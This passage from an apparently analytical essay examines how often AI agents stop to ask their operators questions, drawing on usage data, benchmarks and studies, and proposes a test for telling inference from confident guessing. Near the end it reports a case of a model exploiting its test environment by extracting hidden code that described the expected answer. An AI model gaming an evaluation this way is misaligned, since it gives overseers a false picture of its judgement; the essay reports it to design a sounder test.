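Only 13 per cent of stops were clearly caused by task ambiguity. Some of the stops over a choice between approaches may have been too, if the operator would value the results differently. Another 33 per cent were for information or access that a better-connected agent could often get without asking, so these stops could become rarer even if instructions stay just as vague.

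Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is encouraging evidence that people can become less involved as agents improve, but there are other possible explanations, since the models and the product both changed and the staff may have learned to write better instructions or to trust the agent more. The first figure also counts interventions, which are not the same as questions. For the success rate, Claude itself judged how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded.

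The wider figures have similar problems. They come from one company's product, which people use mostly for software. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect the results. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that capability was not the only cause.

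Anthropic's later study, of sessions up to April 2026, reports about four turns per session and about ten actions per turn, but not how often Claude asked questions. If a turn ends whenever Claude asks a question, as in the earlier study, Claude stopped to ask at most about once every ten actions on average.

The number of actions per prompt also rose with the operator's expertise, from about 5 for novices to 12 for experts. After the researchers adjusted for the type and value of the task, the month, the operator's occupation and the model family, each step on the five-point expertise scale was still associated with 9 per cent more actions, or about 41 per cent more from novice to expert. If check-ins become less frequent, part of the decline could therefore come from operators learning to give better instructions.

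According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of research tasks that agents finished on their own rose between March and October 2026, from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October therefore finished a larger share of the longer tasks than agents in March had finished of the shorter ones.

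A rough check of these figures suggests that longer tasks need less help per hour of work. If every three hours of work carried the same independent chance of needing help, the October share for tasks twice as long would be 0.46 × 0.46, or 21 per cent, but it was 35 per cent. This may be because researchers give agents the long tasks that suit them. The agents' success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users.

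More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still required at least one intervention, according to OpenAI data up to July summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The figures don't separate questions about the researcher's intentions from corrections of the agent's mistakes.

### Whether stronger models ask more

Pu and colleagues' results for simulated office work indicate that how often a model asks questions does not depend mainly on its capability. Models that did equally well with complete instructions asked at very different rates when something was missing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each solved 61.5 per cent of the complete tasks, but on the incomplete versions GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 53.8 per cent, but Sonnet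 asked in 79 per cent of runs and Gemini 3 Pro in 18 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash solved the most complete tasks, 69.2 per cent, and asked in 32 per cent of runs on the incomplete ones.

Across all the models, the correlation between success with complete instructions and the ask rate is about 0.3 for tool use, −0.1 for office work and −0.3 for code repair. These correlations are indistinguishable from zero because each comparison includes only four or five models. The researchers also selected tasks that their reference models could make progress on, which makes the models look more alike in capability than they are.

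A model's query rate varies widely with its circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.99 questions per run when the missing detail was essential and the prompt described a supervisor waiting to help, but 0.22 when agents could usually infer the detail and the prompt described a busy executive. In AM-Bench, the software around the model affected the query rate more than the choice of model did.

Some evidence from newer models suggests that stronger models ask more. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities and habits. In information tasks where the user had left out a requirement, GPT-6 Astra asked the user in 23.0 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, while no other model exceeded 5 per cent.

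However, only 24 per cent of all the models' questions in the benchmark were about something the user had left out. Another 53 per cent were about something the user had already said, and the rest were irrelevant. If GPT-6 Astra's questions were typical and it never asked more than one per case, it asked about the missing requirement in only 5 or 6 per cent of cases.

Runs in which the agent asked a question scored higher than runs of the same task without one for four models, and lower for five. This was partly because 9 per cent of the simulated user's answers contradicted the task. Agents given a contradictory answer scored an average of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others.

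Training can also change a model's capability and its tendency to ask questions separately. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on good examples gave better answers but never asked for clarification. It did ask after they added a reward for useful questions. A version with seven billion parameters asked about more of the ambiguous requests than one with three billion, and its rate of needless questions was only modestly higher. The larger model was therefore more selective under the same training method. But *Asking What Matters* showed with its question writer, CLARITI, that a small model can also learn to ask well.

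Published tests therefore give little basis for predicting a model's query rate from its capability alone. The model's training, the software around it and what the prompt says about the operator have all had large effects on that rate.

### Telling good judgement from confident guessing

A low query rate can mean that an agent has worked out what its operator wants, or that it is guessing without noticing the ambiguity. It may not be possible to distinguish these by task success alone, because a guess at the most common reading is usually right. If 90 per cent of operators use an ambiguous term to refer to revenue, an agent that always assumes revenue will satisfy 90 per cent of them without learning anything about them.

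A better test measures both how often the agent asks and how often it is wrong when it doesn't ask, first with and then without the evidence that would settle the matter. Suppose a set of instructions leaves 100 points open, and the project's files settle each one. The researchers make both readings of each point equally common, so that an agent can't succeed by favouring the popular one. They then delete the evidence and run the test again. The results for two made-up agents might look like this:

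| Agent | Evidence present: asked | Evidence present: wrong without asking | Evidence removed: asked | Evidence removed: wrong without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers from evidence | 4 | 2 | 86 | 7 |
| Guesses confidently | 4 | 48 | 4 | 48 |

Both agents ask about 4 per cent of the points when the evidence is present, but their error counts differ. Removing the evidence shows whether an agent recognises when it no longer has enough information.

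The test needs protection against cheating. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited its test environment, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. An agent that similarly extracted the researchers' list of intended readings would make no mistakes and ask no questions, so it would appear to have excellent judgement.

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which points an instruction leaves open, but the operator can review a random sample of the decisions the agent made without asking. An operator who reviews 60 and objects to none can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the decisions made without asking are objectionable. At half a minute per decision, the review takes 30 minutes, as long as answering six questions at five minutes each.
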